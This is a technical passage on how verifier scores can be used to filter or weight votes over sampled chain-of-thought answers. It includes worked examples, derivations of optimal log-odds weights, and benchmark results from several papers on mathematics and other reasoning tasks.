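When a verifier rejects chains before the vote, the number left varies from question to question, and on a hard question it can be zero. If each chain has a one-in-ten chance of being accepted, the verifier rejects all of ten chains 35% of the time. The program then needs a fallback, such as taking a plain vote over all the chains, returning the best of the rejected ones, drawing more chains, or giving no answer. In *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023) propose answering "unknown" when no chain passes. *VERDICT* (2026), which filters single reasoning steps in problems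 that combine text and images, ranks the rejected candidates by score instead. It needs this fallback on about 15% of steps. Neither system trains its verifier, but a trained verifier can also reject every chain.

In a weighted vote, every chain takes part and its score sets the size of its vote:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_i = a]\, w(s_i)$$

In DiVeRSe, Li and colleagues weighted each chain's vote by its verifier score, $w(s) = s$. Plain voting sets every weight to 1, and a threshold filter sets each weight to 0 or 1.

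The documentation of scorio, a Python library for combining sampled answers, gives formulas for several other weights. One is $e^{s/T}$, where a small $T$ gives nearly all the weight to the top chain and a large $T$ makes the weights nearly equal. Another uses only the order of the scores, so that the top chain of ten gets 10 votes, the next gets 9, and so on. The library can also compare the mean score of each answer instead of the sum. The mean doesn't depend on how many chains agree, so one chain that scores high by chance can beat a large group of good ones.

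### Ten chains under each rule

Suppose a generator writes ten chains for one question. Five end in A, which is wrong, with scores of 0.30, 0.25, 0.35, 0.20 and 0.40. Three end in B, the correct answer, with scores of 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70. Two end in C, which is also wrong, with scores of 0.95 and 0.10. The last row of the table uses log-odds weights, $\log\frac{s}{1-s}$, which are zero at a score of 0.5 and negative below it.

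| Rule | A (wrong) | B (correct) | C (wrong) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain voting | **5** | 3 | 2 | A |
| Best-of-N (highest score) | 0.40 | 0.80 | **0.95** | C |
| Filtered vote, top 4 | 0 | **3** | 1 | B |
| Filtered vote, threshold 0.6 | 0 | **3** | 1 | B |
| Weighted vote, $w = s$ | 1.50 | **2.25** | 1.05 | B |
| Weighted vote by rank | 20 | **24** | 11 | B |
| Weighted vote, log-odds | −4.36 | **3.33** | 0.75 | B |

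The verifier's one serious mistake is scoring a chain that ends in C at 0.95. Best-of-N depends entirely on that chain. But the filtered and weighted votes need more support for an answer, and C's only other chain scores 0.10.

The answer also depends on the settings. The rank filter returns B if it keeps three to six chains. If it keeps eight or more, it includes enough of A's chains for A to win the vote. With weights of $e^{s/T}$, the result is A at $T = 1$, B at $T = 0.5$ and C at $T = 0.1$. A developer who picks $T$ without checking it on questions with known answers could get any of the three.

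Now suppose the verifier raises the score of each of A's five chains to 0.5. The ordinary weighted vote switches to A, by 2.5 to 2.25, even though the verifier rates A's chains as likely to be wrong as right and B's three as probably correct. With log-odds weights, A's chains each have a weight of zero, so B still wins with 3.33. The top-4 filter and the rank weights also still give B, because the order of the scores has not changed. A threshold of 0.6 still rejects all of A's chains, but one of exactly 0.5 would let them through.

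Some programs switch between rules. *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation* (2025) describes one that returns the most common answer unless the vote is uncertain, in which case it returns the answer of the highest-scored chain. On the ten chains above, it could return only A or C. On MATH, with 128 samples from GPT-4o, the paper's uncertainty-aware rules beat both plain voting and the standard use of the verifier. On two of three tests with GSMPlus, another set of mathematics problems, plain voting was much worse than the verifier, and combining them brought no further gain.

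### When filtering rescues or loses the correct answer

With many chains, two numbers for each answer determine the result of a filtered vote. Let $p_a$ be the probability that a chain ends in answer $a$, and let $\alpha_a$ be the share of those chains that the verifier accepts. Of $N$ chains, about $N p_a \alpha_a$ end in $a$ and pass the filter. As $N$ grows, random variation becomes small compared with the gaps between these totals. The correct answer $c$ therefore wins if

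$$p_c\,\alpha_c > p_w\,\alpha_w \quad \text{for every wrong answer } w$$

Here $\alpha_c$ is the true acceptance rate on this question, and $\alpha_w$ is the false acceptance rate for one particular wrong answer. The table shows one question where filtering changes the winner of the vote from a wrong answer to the correct one, and another where it does the reverse.

| Question | Answer | Share of chains | Acceptance rate | Accepted per 100 chains |
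|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue | Correct | 0.30 | 0.9 | **27** |
| Rescue | Most common wrong | 0.50 | 0.2 | 10 |
| Loss | Correct | 0.40 | 0.5 | 20 |
| Loss | Most common wrong | 0.30 | 0.7 | **21** |

Dividing the condition by $p_c\,\alpha_w$ gives a simpler test:

$$\frac{\alpha_c}{\alpha_w} > \frac{p_w}{p_c}$$

On the rescue question, the wrong answer is 1.67 times as common as the correct one, so the correct answer wins the filtered vote only if the verifier accepts correct chains at more than 1.67 times the rate for that wrong answer. The actual ratio is 4.5. If the correct answer already leads the plain vote, the required ratio is below 1, so filtering can remove that lead only if the verifier accepts chains for some wrong answer at a higher rate than correct chains.

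This can happen with a verifier that works well on average. It may accept 90% of correct chains and 20% of wrong ones across a benchmark, but 70% of the chains that make one tempting mistake. Error concentration makes this more serious because when many chains share a mistake, many wrong votes can pass the filter.

The effect of filtering also depends on the number of chains sampled. Suppose that no other answer is common enough to win. With 40 chains, a normal approximation gives the filtered vote about a 97% chance of being right on the rescue question, compared with about 7% for plain voting. On the loss question, the accepted votes split almost evenly between the right and wrong answers, so the filtered result stays close to a coin toss even with many chains. With 100 chains, plain voting is right about 89% of the time and the filtered vote about 44%. The wrong answer would win the filtered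 vote 95% of the time only with roughly 11,000 chains. At ordinary sample sizes, a filter can therefore do most of its damage by removing the right answer's clear lead, well before the wrong answer wins reliably.

The condition also applies to a rank filter that keeps a fixed share of the chains, except that the threshold adjusts to each question. This filter always leaves some chains to vote, even on a question where every chain is poor. If a filter instead keeps a fixed number of chains, such as the top five, those chains become a smaller and higher-scoring part of the pool as $N$ grows, and the rule increasingly resembles best-of-N.

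### Weighted votes and best-of-N with many chains

In a weighted vote, the mean score takes the place of the acceptance rate. If chains that end in $a$ have a mean score of $\mu_a$, their total is about $N p_a \mu_a$, and the correct answer wins with many chains if

$$p_c\,\mu_c > p_w\,\mu_w \quad \text{for every wrong answer } w$$

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* that the chance of a correct result goes to 1 under this condition, and to 0 if the inequality is reversed for any wrong answer. They assumed that each answer's scores follow a normal distribution. Wu and colleagues had already proved convergence to the same limit without that assumption.

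Weighted voting can do worse than plain voting even when the verifier gives correct chains higher scores on average. Wu and colleagues also remarked that weighted voting has a higher limit than plain voting whenever the verifier meets this condition, but their theorem doesn't support such a broad claim. Suppose 40% of chains are correct, with a mean score of 0.5. One wrong answer has 30% of the chains and a mean score of 0.7, and the other 30% are scattered over many wrong answers with a mean score of 0.1. Wrong chains then have a mean score of 0.4 overall, so the verifier is better than random on this question. The correct answer would win a plain vote, but it loses the weighted vote by 0.20 to 0.21. The verifier has to separate the correct answer from its closest competitor, and an average over all wrong chains doesn't show whether it does.

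Even exact scores don't guarantee a correct weighted vote if wrong answers can earn partial credit. *Best-of-Majority* (2025) gives a case in which the best response has a reward of 1 and several others have a reward of 0.5. If the weights equal the rewards and each of the other responses is four times as common as the best one, each gets twice the best one's total. Drawing more samples makes this result more certain. An exact verifier of final-answer correctness would avoid the problem, because it would give every wrong chain a score of 0. Real verifiers give wrong chains positive scores, and with $w(s) = s$ those scores add up in the same way.

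Best-of-N depends on the highest scores, so the average matters less as $N$ grows. Nguyen and colleagues show that, with normally distributed scores, the answer whose scores vary most eventually wins, even if its mean is low. Suppose correct chains average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and wrong chains average 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.2. If both kinds are equally common, the top score usually belongs to a correct chain in a small sample, but to a wrong one after a few thousand chains. Real scores can't exceed 1, so the exact result doesn't carry over, but wrong chains with rare high scores are still a danger. Cobbe and colleagues found that best-of-N with their 6B verifier improved up to 400 chains per problem and then got worse. They suggest that a larger search finds more wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

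### The best weights under a simple model

The log-odds weights in the worked example approximate a rule that Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2026) derive in *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling*. The rule picks the most probable answer given all the chains and scores, treating all answers as equally likely beforehand.

Their model assumes that the sample contains $m$ different answers, one of them correct, and that the generator gives the correct answer with probability $q$ and each wrong answer with probability $(1-q)/(m-1)$. It also assumes that, once the correct answer is fixed, the chains are independent and each score depends only on its own chain. Let $f_1(s)$ be the frequency of score $s$ among correct chains and $f_0(s)$ its frequency among wrong chains.

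If answer $a$ is correct, then every chain that ends in $a$ is right and every other chain is wrong. The log-probability of the whole sample is therefore

$$\log L(a) = \sum_{i:\,a_i = a} \log\big[q\,f_1(s_i)\big] + \sum_{i:\,a_i \neq a} \log\left[\frac{1-q}{m-1}\,f_0(s_i)\right]$$

To compare answers, subtract the amount that the sample would have if every chain were wrong, which is the second kind of term summed over all the chains. This amount is the same for every candidate answer, so subtracting it cannot change the winner. The terms for chains that don't end in $a$ cancel. Each chain that does end in $a$ contributes

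$$w_i = \log\frac{f_1(s_i)}{f_0(s_i)} + \log\frac{q\,(m-1)}{1-q}$$

The best rule is thus a weighted vote. The first term in each chain's weight is a log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common the chain's score is among correct chains than among wrong ones. If a score of 0.8 is four times as common among correct chains, this term is $\log 4$, or 1.39. The second term reflects the generator's reliability on this question. With $q = 0.4$ and $m = 3$ answers, it is 0.29. It is zero when $q = 1/m$, because the correct answer is then no more likely than any particular wrong one.

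The formula includes plain voting as a special case. If the scores carry no information, the likelihood term is zero and all chains have equal weight. The most common answer then wins as long as $q$ is above $1/m$. If $q$ is below $1/m$, each vote counts against its own answer and the least common answer wins, because the model assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely, which makes the correct answer rarer than any of them. Choosing the least common answer would be unsafe in practice because $q$ is rarely known.

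Calibration explains the link to log-odds. Suppose the verifier is calibrated, so that a share $s$ of the chains with score $s$ are correct, and that a share $\pi$ of all chains are correct. By Bayes' rule, the likelihood term equals

$$\log\frac{s}{1-s} - \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

On a question of average difficulty, $q = \pi$, and the whole weight simplifies to $\log\frac{s}{1-s} + \log(m-1)$. This is zero at $s = 1/m$, so with three candidate answers, a chain adds to its answer's total if it scores above 1/3 and subtracts from it if it scores below. In the worked example with A's scores raised to 0.5, these weights give A a total of 3.47 and B a total of 5.41, so B still wins.

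### Why low scores should count against an answer

With $w(s) = s$, even a poor chain adds to its answer's total. Ten chains with scores of 0.2 total 2.0, which beats the 1.8 from two chains with scores of 0.9. But a score of 0.2 from a calibrated verifier means the chain is probably wrong, and ten such chains aren't a good reason to believe their answer. With log-odds weights and a zero point of 0.5, the ten chains total −13.9 and the two good chains total 4.4. Plain voting ignores this negative evidence, and best-of-N uses only the top score. A threshold filter stops poor chains from adding support but doesn't let them subtract any.

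Negative weights cause other problems. If every answer has a negative total, the one closest to zero wins, and that can be an answer with a single poor chain rather than one with several slightly better chains. If the verifier misjudges a sound but unusual method, each additional chain that uses the method to reach the correct answer would also lower that answer's total.

Log-odds also magnify extreme scores. A score of 0.999 has a weight of 6.9, about the same as five chains with scores of 0.8. The cable-bill example showed that a verifier can give 0.999 to a chain with a plain arithmetic mistake. A score of exactly 1 has infinite weight, and scorio rejects scores of 0 or 1 when this rule is used. A developer can avoid the problem by capping the scores or by using linear weights, $w(s) = s - b$, where $b$ is the zero point.

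### Tests on 35 pairs of models

Kuang and colleagues tested the rules on 35 pairings of five generators with seven process verifiers. The generators were Mistral-7B, two Qwen2.5 models and two DeepSeek models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters each. For each pairing, they fitted the weights on questions with known answers and tested them on other questions. They tried log-odds weights with an adjustable zero point, linear weights, and weights calculated by estimating each part of the formula directly.

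The table shows accuracy on MATH training problems with 32 chains each, averaged over the five generators. The last column uses the correct answers to estimate the best weights separately for each test question, so it shows how accurate the formula could be if its inputs were known perfectly.

| Verifier | Plain voting | Best-of-N | Weighted, $w = s$ | Weighted, log-odds | Best weights per question |
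|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-PRM800K-7B | 57.1% | 52.7% | 57.4% | 57.6% | 61.7% |
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 57.1% | 61.8% | 60.8% | 63.3% | 66.5% |
| Llama3.1-Mistral-8B | 57.1% | 58.3% | 59.4% | 62.6% | 65.3% |
| Llama3.1-DS-8B | 57.1% | 58.9% | 59.7% | 61.5% | 65.0% |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 59.2% | 65.3% | 63.5% | 65.9% | 68.4% |

Plain voting ignores the verifier, so its higher figure in the Skywork row suggests a difference in the data. Comparisons within a row are therefore safer than comparisons between rows.

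Log-odds weights beat ordinary weights by 0.2 to 3.2 points in the table. Most of the gain came from the two DeepSeek generators. With Qwen-PRM-7B as the verifier, accuracy rose from 59.9% to 65.1% for DeepSeek-1.5B and from 56.8% to 62.9% for DeepSeek-7B. The other three generators gained at most 0.6 points. Best-of-N also beat the ordinary weighted vote for both DeepSeek models with this verifier, which suggests that $w = s$ gave too much weight to their many low-scored chains.

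These test questions also favour verifiers trained on PRM800K, which leaves out only the MATH-500 problems and so probably contains the problems in the table. MATH-500 is a fairer test. With 112 chains per problem, switching from ordinary to log-odds weights changed the score by between −0.1 and +2.4 points across the same five verifiers. The test set had only 300 questions, so a gain of 0.6 points for one generator means about two more correct answers. Best-of-N did worse than plain voting with three of the five verifiers.

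Kuang and colleagues found that, averaged over all 35 pairs, the log-odds vote matched the ordinary weighted vote with 37.1% of the computation on MATH and 21.3% on MATH-500. Such savings can be large even when the accuracy gain is small, because accuracy rises slowly as chains are added. Gaining another point of accuracy by sampling alone may take several times as many chains.

The evidence for negative weights is reasonably good. When Kuang and colleagues tuned the zero point $b$ on questions with known answers, the best value was above zero for every generator. This is informative for linear weights because the search also allowed values down to −1. With log-odds weights, any allowed value above zero gives some possible scores a negative weight. The best zero point also varied between generators, so the same score from a verifier may need a different weight when the generator changes.

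The gains were smaller outside mathematics. Kuang and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the generator and VersaPRM as the verifier on questions from 11 fields, including law, history and physics. With 16 chains, plain voting averaged 54.6%, the ordinary weighted vote 57.7% and the log-odds vote 58.8%. When they fitted the weights on one field and tested them on the others, the log-odds vote averaged 58.2%, compared with 57.6% for ordinary weights. The weights seem to transfer better between subjects than between generators.

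Other recent tests show that a score can be too weak for any weighting to help much. *Hidden States as Early Signals* (2026) used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B to weight 64 chains from two newer reasoning models. For Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the weighted vote beat plain voting by 0.8 points on AIME 2025, 2.5 on HMMT 2025 and 0.6 on GPQA Diamond. For DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, the changes were 0, +1.7 and −0.7. The paper also tested its own scorer, a small network that takes the generator's hidden states as input. Weighting with that scorer gained 1.1 to 6.7 points over plain voting in the same six comparisons.

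### Why the exact formula does not win

The version that estimates each part of the formula directly should do best in theory, but the simple log-odds weights usually beat it. With Qwen-PRM-7B on MATH, the direct version averaged 60.2% and the log-odds weights averaged 63.3%. Kuang and colleagues traced this to the best weighting curve varying widely between questions, so that one curve for the whole dataset fitted many of them badly. For most verifiers, the estimate of $q$ was also off by more than 0.2 on average.

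Kuang and colleagues checked this explanation in two ways. In a separate run with Qwen-PRM-7B, the direct method averaged 58.5%. It rose to 62.6% with the true score distributions for each question, to 62.4% with the true value of $q$, and to 65.8% with both. They then replaced the verifier with random scores, drawn from one distribution for all correct chains and another for all wrong ones. The direct method did best in this test, at 57.1%, compared with 55.8% for log-odds weights and 53.3% for plain voting. The formula therefore works when its assumptions hold, but its inputs are hard to estimate for a new question. They also tried to train a model to predict the best curve for each question, but did not succeed.

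### Are the chains independent?

Chains sampled separately from the same prompt are independent for a given question. They can still look strongly correlated across a benchmark, because all the chains for a hard question are likely to fail. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (Liu, 2026) models this by giving each question its own success probability, which all its chains share.

One of Liu's examples has two kinds of yes-or-no question. Chains are right 80% of the time on three fifths of the questions and 30% of the time on the rest, so a single chain is right 60% of the time. As chains are added, plain voting becomes steadily more accurate on the easier questions and less accurate on the harder ones. The gains are faster at first, so overall accuracy rises to 63% with five chains. With many more chains, it falls back to 60%, because the vote is almost always right on the easier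 questions and almost always wrong on the harder ones.

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a formula for the effect of correlated votes. If each of $N$ votes is right with probability $p$ and the average correlation between two votes is $\rho$, the share of correct votes has variance

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N}\,\big(1 + (N-1)\rho\big)$$

As $N$ grows, the variance of the share of correct chains approaches $p(1-p)\rho$ instead of zero. In Liu's example, the correlation $\rho$ is 0.25, so the share of correct chains among 40 varies across questions as much as it would with about four independent chains.

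This variation enters the weight formula through $q$. For a yes-or-no question, the generator term is $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, which should be 1.39 on Liu's easier questions and −0.85 on the harder ones. Using the average success rate of 60% would set it to 0.41 on both, which has the wrong sign for the harder questions, two fifths of the total. An error of more than 0.2 in the estimate of $q$, as in Kuang and colleagues' tests, is enough to make the sign wrong on these questions.

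The scores may also depend on one another. If five chains make the same subtle mistake and the verifier misses it, all five get high scores, which the formula treats as separate pieces of evidence. If each score is three times as common among correct chains as among incorrect ones, the combined likelihood ratio is $3^5 = 243$, although the five scores reflect a single failure of the verifier. Kuang and colleagues list the independence assumptions among the limitations of their work.

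### Are wrong answers evenly spread?

The model also assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely, which can be far from true, as the collision indices of up to 0.77 in Althoubi's tests show. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found the same pattern across repeated experiments. Several people separately ran the same GPQA questions with different prompts, and GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every person on 28% of the questions and for at least one person on 50%.

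Some of this agreement came from the position of the options. When the researchers shuffled them, voting accuracy fell from 50% to 29% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 46% to 39% for GPT-4.1. The test had only 48 questions and the confidence intervals overlap, so the size of the effect is uncertain. On AIME, where the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, confident errors were often scattered. The assumption that errors spread evenly is therefore probably less wrong for open-ended mathematics than for multiple choice.

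A popular wrong answer can change the sign of the generator term. Suppose there are five possible answers and $q = 0.3$. The formula assumes that each wrong answer has a probability of 0.175, so it adds $\log(0.3/0.175) = 0.54$ for every vote. If one wrong answer in fact has a probability of 0.5, each vote for it should instead add $\log(0.3/0.5) = -0.51$ in a comparison with the correct answer. Making this correction would require knowing which popular answer is wrong, so the verifier's scores have to offset the error.

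Using several generators doesn't necessarily spread the errors across different wrong answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%.

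### Comparing chains with one another

All the rules so far score each chain separately, and sometimes the scores favour wrong answers so strongly that none of the rules can pick the right one. *Joint Consistency* (Yao, Gastpar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the November 2025 HMMT, a mathematics competition for secondary schools. The correct answer was 254, but six chains from different models gave five different answers. Two chains ended in 128, so plain voting chose 128. A language model judge gave 1.0 to a chain that ended in 0 and only 0.1 to the one correct chain, so best-of-N and the weighted vote both chose 0.

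Yao and colleagues also ask the judge to compare chains in pairs, since it may be easier to tell which of two solutions is better than to give either one an accurate score. Let $x_i$ be 1 if chain $i$ ends in the candidate answer and 0 otherwise. Their method chooses the answer that minimises

$$H(x) = -\mu \sum_i h_i x_i - \sum_{i,j} J_{ij}\, x_i x_j$$

Each $h_i$ is the separate score of chain $i$, and $J_{ij}$ measures how similarly chains $i$ and $j$ do in comparisons with the other chains. The setting $\mu$ controls how much the separate scores count. If every $J_{ij}$ is zero, the method is an ordinary weighted vote, and if every $h_i$ is also 1, it is plain voting. On the HMMT problem, the comparisons were enough to select 254.

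Comparing every pair of $N$ chains takes on the order of $N^2$ judgments. Yao and colleagues reduce this by comparing a few chains from each of the most common answers. On a set of hard competition problems, comparing chains from only the top four answers beat the weighted vote. The judge in these tests was a prompted model, GPT-OSS-20B, rather than a trained verifier, and many of the chains came from different generators. The method may help less when all the chains come from one generator and repeat the same mistake, because the judge has little basis for choosing between two chains with the same flaw.

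## How much verifiers gain on different kinds of task

On mathematics problems, weighting votes by a verifier's scores usually improves accuracy by a few percentage points over plain voting on the same chains. On other tasks, published changes range from a loss of about 4 points, with a very small verifier, to a gain of 60, with a verifier trained on labelled examples of the test task.

### Early results on eight benchmarks

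In 2022, Li and colleagues tested DiVeRSe with three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 family. DiVeRSe weights each chain's vote by a small verifier's score. They sampled 100 chains per question. Five of their benchmarks contain arithmetic word problems. CommonsenseQA has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that require several facts, and CLUTRR has questions about how two people in a short story are related.

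| Task | Plain voting, code-davinci-002 | DiVeRSe, code-davinci-002 | Gain | Gain, text-davinci-002 | Gain, davinci |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76.7% | 82.3% | +5.6 | +12.0 | +12.0 |
| AsDiv | 86.2% | 88.7% | +2.5 | +6.6 | +4.8 |
| MultiArith | 98.6% | 99.8% | +1.2 | +8.0 | +19.0 |
| SVAMP | 85.8% | 87.0% | +1.2 | +4.5 | +2.3 |
| SingleEq | 93.7% | 94.9% | +1.2 | −0.7 | +5.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 77.3% | 79.9% | +2.6 | +6.3 | +17.6 |
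| StrategyQA | 77.6% | 78.6% | +1.0 | +5.0 | +0.7 |
| CLUTRR | 35.6% | 95.9% | +60.3 | +58.9 | +50.0 |

Apart from CLUTRR, the gains were mostly smaller for code-davinci-002, the strongest of the three generators, which had less room to improve. Some of its gains amount to only a few questions, such as the 1.2 points on SingleEq, which is six more correct answers out of 508. The larger GSM8K improvement in the paper's abstract, from 74.4% to 83.2%, compares different generators, because 74.4% is the plain-voting score of PaLM-540B.

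Even the like-for-like gains come partly from varied prompts rather than the verifier. Plain voting drew all 100 chains from a single prompt, while DiVeRSe drew 20 chains from each of five prompts with different worked examples. Li and colleagues also ran a plain vote on the chains from the varied prompts, so the next table can separate the two effects for GSM8K. "Verifier alone" means choosing by verifier score without a vote.

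| Generator | Plain voting, one prompt | Plain voting, five prompts | Verifier alone, five prompts | Weighted vote, five prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | 18.9% | 21.3% | 27.0% | 30.6% |
| text-davinci-002 | 58.2% | 61.3% | 62.7% | 68.9% |
| code-davinci-002 | 76.7% | 80.0% | 65.9% | 82.3% |

For code-davinci-002, the varied prompts added 3.3 points and the verifier added only 2.3. The prompts added about as much for the other two generators, but the verifier added 7.6 points for text-davinci-002 and 9.3 for davinci.

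With code-davinci-002, choosing answers by verifier score alone did 14 points worse than the plain vote. This generator was right far more often than text-davinci-002, but switching to it improved the verifier's results by only about three points, probably because the small verifier had reached its limit. Weighting the votes by the verifier's scores still beat both the plain vote and the verifier alone for all three generators.

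The verifier's gain on CommonsenseQA is harder to establish because the paper reports two different scores for plain voting with code-davinci-002 and varied prompts, 78.8% in one table and 75.4% in another. The vote weighted by the verifier, without step labels, scored 78.8%, so the verifier added either nothing or 3.4 points.

### Why the kinship task gained 60 points

In a typical CLUTRR question, Roy is eating lunch with his son John and his wife Mary, and the model must say how John is related to Mary. Li and colleagues listed the 18 possible relations after each question. With varied prompts, a plain vote over code-davinci-002's chains was right 43.8% of the time. The verifier alone was right 95.9% of the time, and combining it with the vote did not change the accuracy.

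The verifier could only pick a relation that appeared among the 100 chains, so the correct one must have appeared for at least 95.9% of the questions. This is not surprising with only 18 options. The generators could produce the correct relation but could not reliably favor it over the others.

The verifier learned to do this from 1,000 labelled questions in CLUTRR's training set. The task has a limited set of rules, such as that a husband's son is usually the wife's son, and a small text classifier can probably learn many of them directly. The results fit this explanation. The three generators differed greatly on GSM8K, but the verifier used alone scored between 93.2% and 95.9% on CLUTRR whichever one wrote the chains.

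The GSM8K verifier also had 1,000 training questions from its own benchmark, but word problems vary much more in the steps they need, so knowing the rules of one problem helps less with the next. For CLUTRR, it is fairer to compare the result with other systems built for the task. The best earlier fine-tuned model had scored 67.0%, and a system with hand-written rules had scored 100%. Most of the 60-point gain therefore comes from training on the task at all, and it is a poor guide to what a verifier would add on a task without labelled examples.

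### A strong process verifier on MATH

The process verifier that Lightman and colleagues built from GPT-4 in 2023 was much larger. Choosing its highest-scored chain out of 1,860 solved 78.2% of the 500 MATH problems kept for testing. Their outcome verifier did only slightly better than plain voting. The process verifier beat both at every number of chains, and its lead grew with the number of chains. The two verifiers had different training data, so the gap between them does not measure the effect of step labels alone.

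Lightman and colleagues also tried weighting the votes by the process verifier's scores, but this did not noticeably improve on best-of-N. In contrast, adding the vote to DiVeRSe's verifier raised accuracy by 16 points with code-davinci-002 on GSM8K. The process verifier was probably better, so its top-scored chain was more often right and voting had fewer errors to correct.

In one example from Lightman and colleagues, the task is to simplify $\tan 100^\circ + 4\sin 100^\circ$. The generator solved it in 0.1% of attempts, or about two chains in 1,860, and the process verifier gave its highest score to a correct one. In a plain vote, two correct chains would win only if almost every wrong chain gave a different answer. Lightman and colleagues chose the example to illustrate a success, so it doesn't show how often the verifier finds such rare solutions.

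"Let's Verify Step by Step" divided the problems into five groups by how often the generator solved them. The process verifier did better than the outcome verifier in all five groups, including the easiest. Drawing more chains helped most on the hardest problems, where a correct chain may not appear until the sample is large.

### Five tasks with small open models

More recently, *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared plain and weighted voting on several kinds of task with three small generators: Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma3 4B. The verifier for every task was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process verifier for mathematics, and each chain's weight was the product of its step scores.

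MATH-500 and OlympiadBench test mathematics, the latter with olympiad-level problems. The other three tasks are ScienceQA, which has school science questions; CommonsenseQA; and Knights and Knaves, which has logic puzzles about islanders who either always tell the truth or always lie. All figures are averages over five runs, and gains are in percentage points.

| Task | Plain voting, Qwen, 25 chains | Weighted vote, Qwen, 25 chains | Gain, Qwen, 25 chains | Gain, Qwen, 5 chains | Gain, Llama, 25 chains | Gain, Gemma, 25 chains |
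|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 76.5% | 80.5% | +4.0 | +2.8 | +6.4 | +2.2 |
| OlympiadBench | 38.7% | 43.6% | +4.9 | +3.2 | +3.2 | +1.8 |
| ScienceQA | 63.4% | 67.0% | +3.6 | +2.5 | −2.0 | +6.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 46.6% | 49.8% | +3.2 | +2.3 | +0.4 | +1.9 |
| Knights and Knaves | 56.0% | 56.2% | +0.2 | −3.2 | −2.4 | +3.8 |

The weighted vote was better on both mathematical tasks for every generator. On the other three tasks, the same verifier's effect with 25 chains ranged from a loss of 2.4 points to a gain of 6.5. Its gains for Qwen on science and everyday knowledge were almost as large as on mathematics, so what it learned from mathematics is of some use on other tasks.

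On ScienceQA, the verifier's effect can depend heavily on the generator. When the number of chains rose from 5 to 25, Gemma's plain-vote accuracy fell from 75.1% to 74.3%, and the verifier then added 6.5 points. With the same increase, Llama's plain-vote accuracy rose from 69.5% to 82.7%, and the verifier then lowered it by 2 points. A verifier may help more when extra votes have stopped helping, though this isn't a general rule, since Llama gained from both extra chains and the verifier on MATH-500.

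The puzzle results need more caution because there are only 100 puzzles and, with two options per question, Qwen's 56.0% accuracy is not far above guessing. With 5 chains, the weighted vote's accuracy fell from 54.6% to 51.4%. The results also depended heavily on how Fadeeva and colleagues combined the step scores. Using the lowest step score instead of the product raised the weighted vote's accuracy over 25 chains from 56.2% to 65.3%.

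The nine-point improvement on puzzles from using the minimum step score instead of the product may be specific to this set-up. Multiplying step scores penalises long chains, but length doesn't seem to fully explain the improvement. Qwen's chains averaged 10.5 steps on puzzles and 9.9 on CommonsenseQA, yet the same change made a difference of only 0.2 points on CommonsenseQA. With another way of generating the chains, using the minimum lowered puzzle accuracy from 60.4% to 58.0%.

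Fadeeva and colleagues also tested ReProbe, a verifier with about 20 million parameters that reads the generator's hidden states. With 25 chains from Qwen, its weighted vote was 1.5 percentage points more accurate than plain voting on OlympiadBench. It was 1.6 points less accurate on ScienceQA and 4.2 points less accurate on CommonsenseQA, where accuracy fell from 47.8% to 43.6%. Averaged over all five tasks, the weighted vote lowered accuracy from 55.5% to 55.0%.

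In one ScienceQA example, the question is whether the word "pink" would be on a dictionary page with the guide words "parrot" and "property". It would, because it falls between them alphabetically. Two of three chains answered yes, and the 7B verifier gave them scores of 0.001 and 0.074. The third answered no, on the grounds that pink is a colour unrelated to parrots or property, and the verifier gave it 0.416. The weighted vote therefore chose the wrong answer by 0.416 to 0.075.

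The low scores had some justification, since neither of the chains that answered yes used alphabetical order. One concluded that the word would not be on the page but still selected "yes". However, the verifier wrongly gave a much higher score to a chain with equally confused reasoning. A verifier that penalises poor reasoning can remove correct votes when such reasoning reaches the right answer, as it easily can on multiple-choice questions.

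Qwen's 3.6-point gain on ScienceQA is close to the 3.1 points that an ordinary weighted vote added in Kuang and colleagues' tests on 11 fields. Developers can also train a verifier on the subject it will judge, as *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) does for each subject in MMLU-Pro, including law.

### Where the gains come from

A verifier can improve on the vote only when some chains are right and the vote is wrong. Li and colleagues give two examples from code-davinci-002. In a GSM8K problem, Aaron has 5 more jewels than half of Raymond's 40, and Siobhan has 2 fewer than Aaron. The correct answer for Siobhan is 23, which 32 chains gave, but 33 gave 20. In a StrategyQA question about visiting two places in New York State on the same day, 62 chains answered no and 38 correctly answered yes.

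DiVeRSe picked the correct answer both times. To outweigh the wrong answer's extra votes, the correct chains needed a mean score only 3% higher than the wrong chains' in the jewels problem, but 63% higher in the StrategyQA question.

*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (Korman, 2026) measured how much of a verifier's gain comes from questions like these. The generator was Qwen3-0.6B, trained with reinforcement learning on each of two tasks, GSM8K and Countdown. Countdown asks for an arithmetic expression that uses four given numbers to reach a target.

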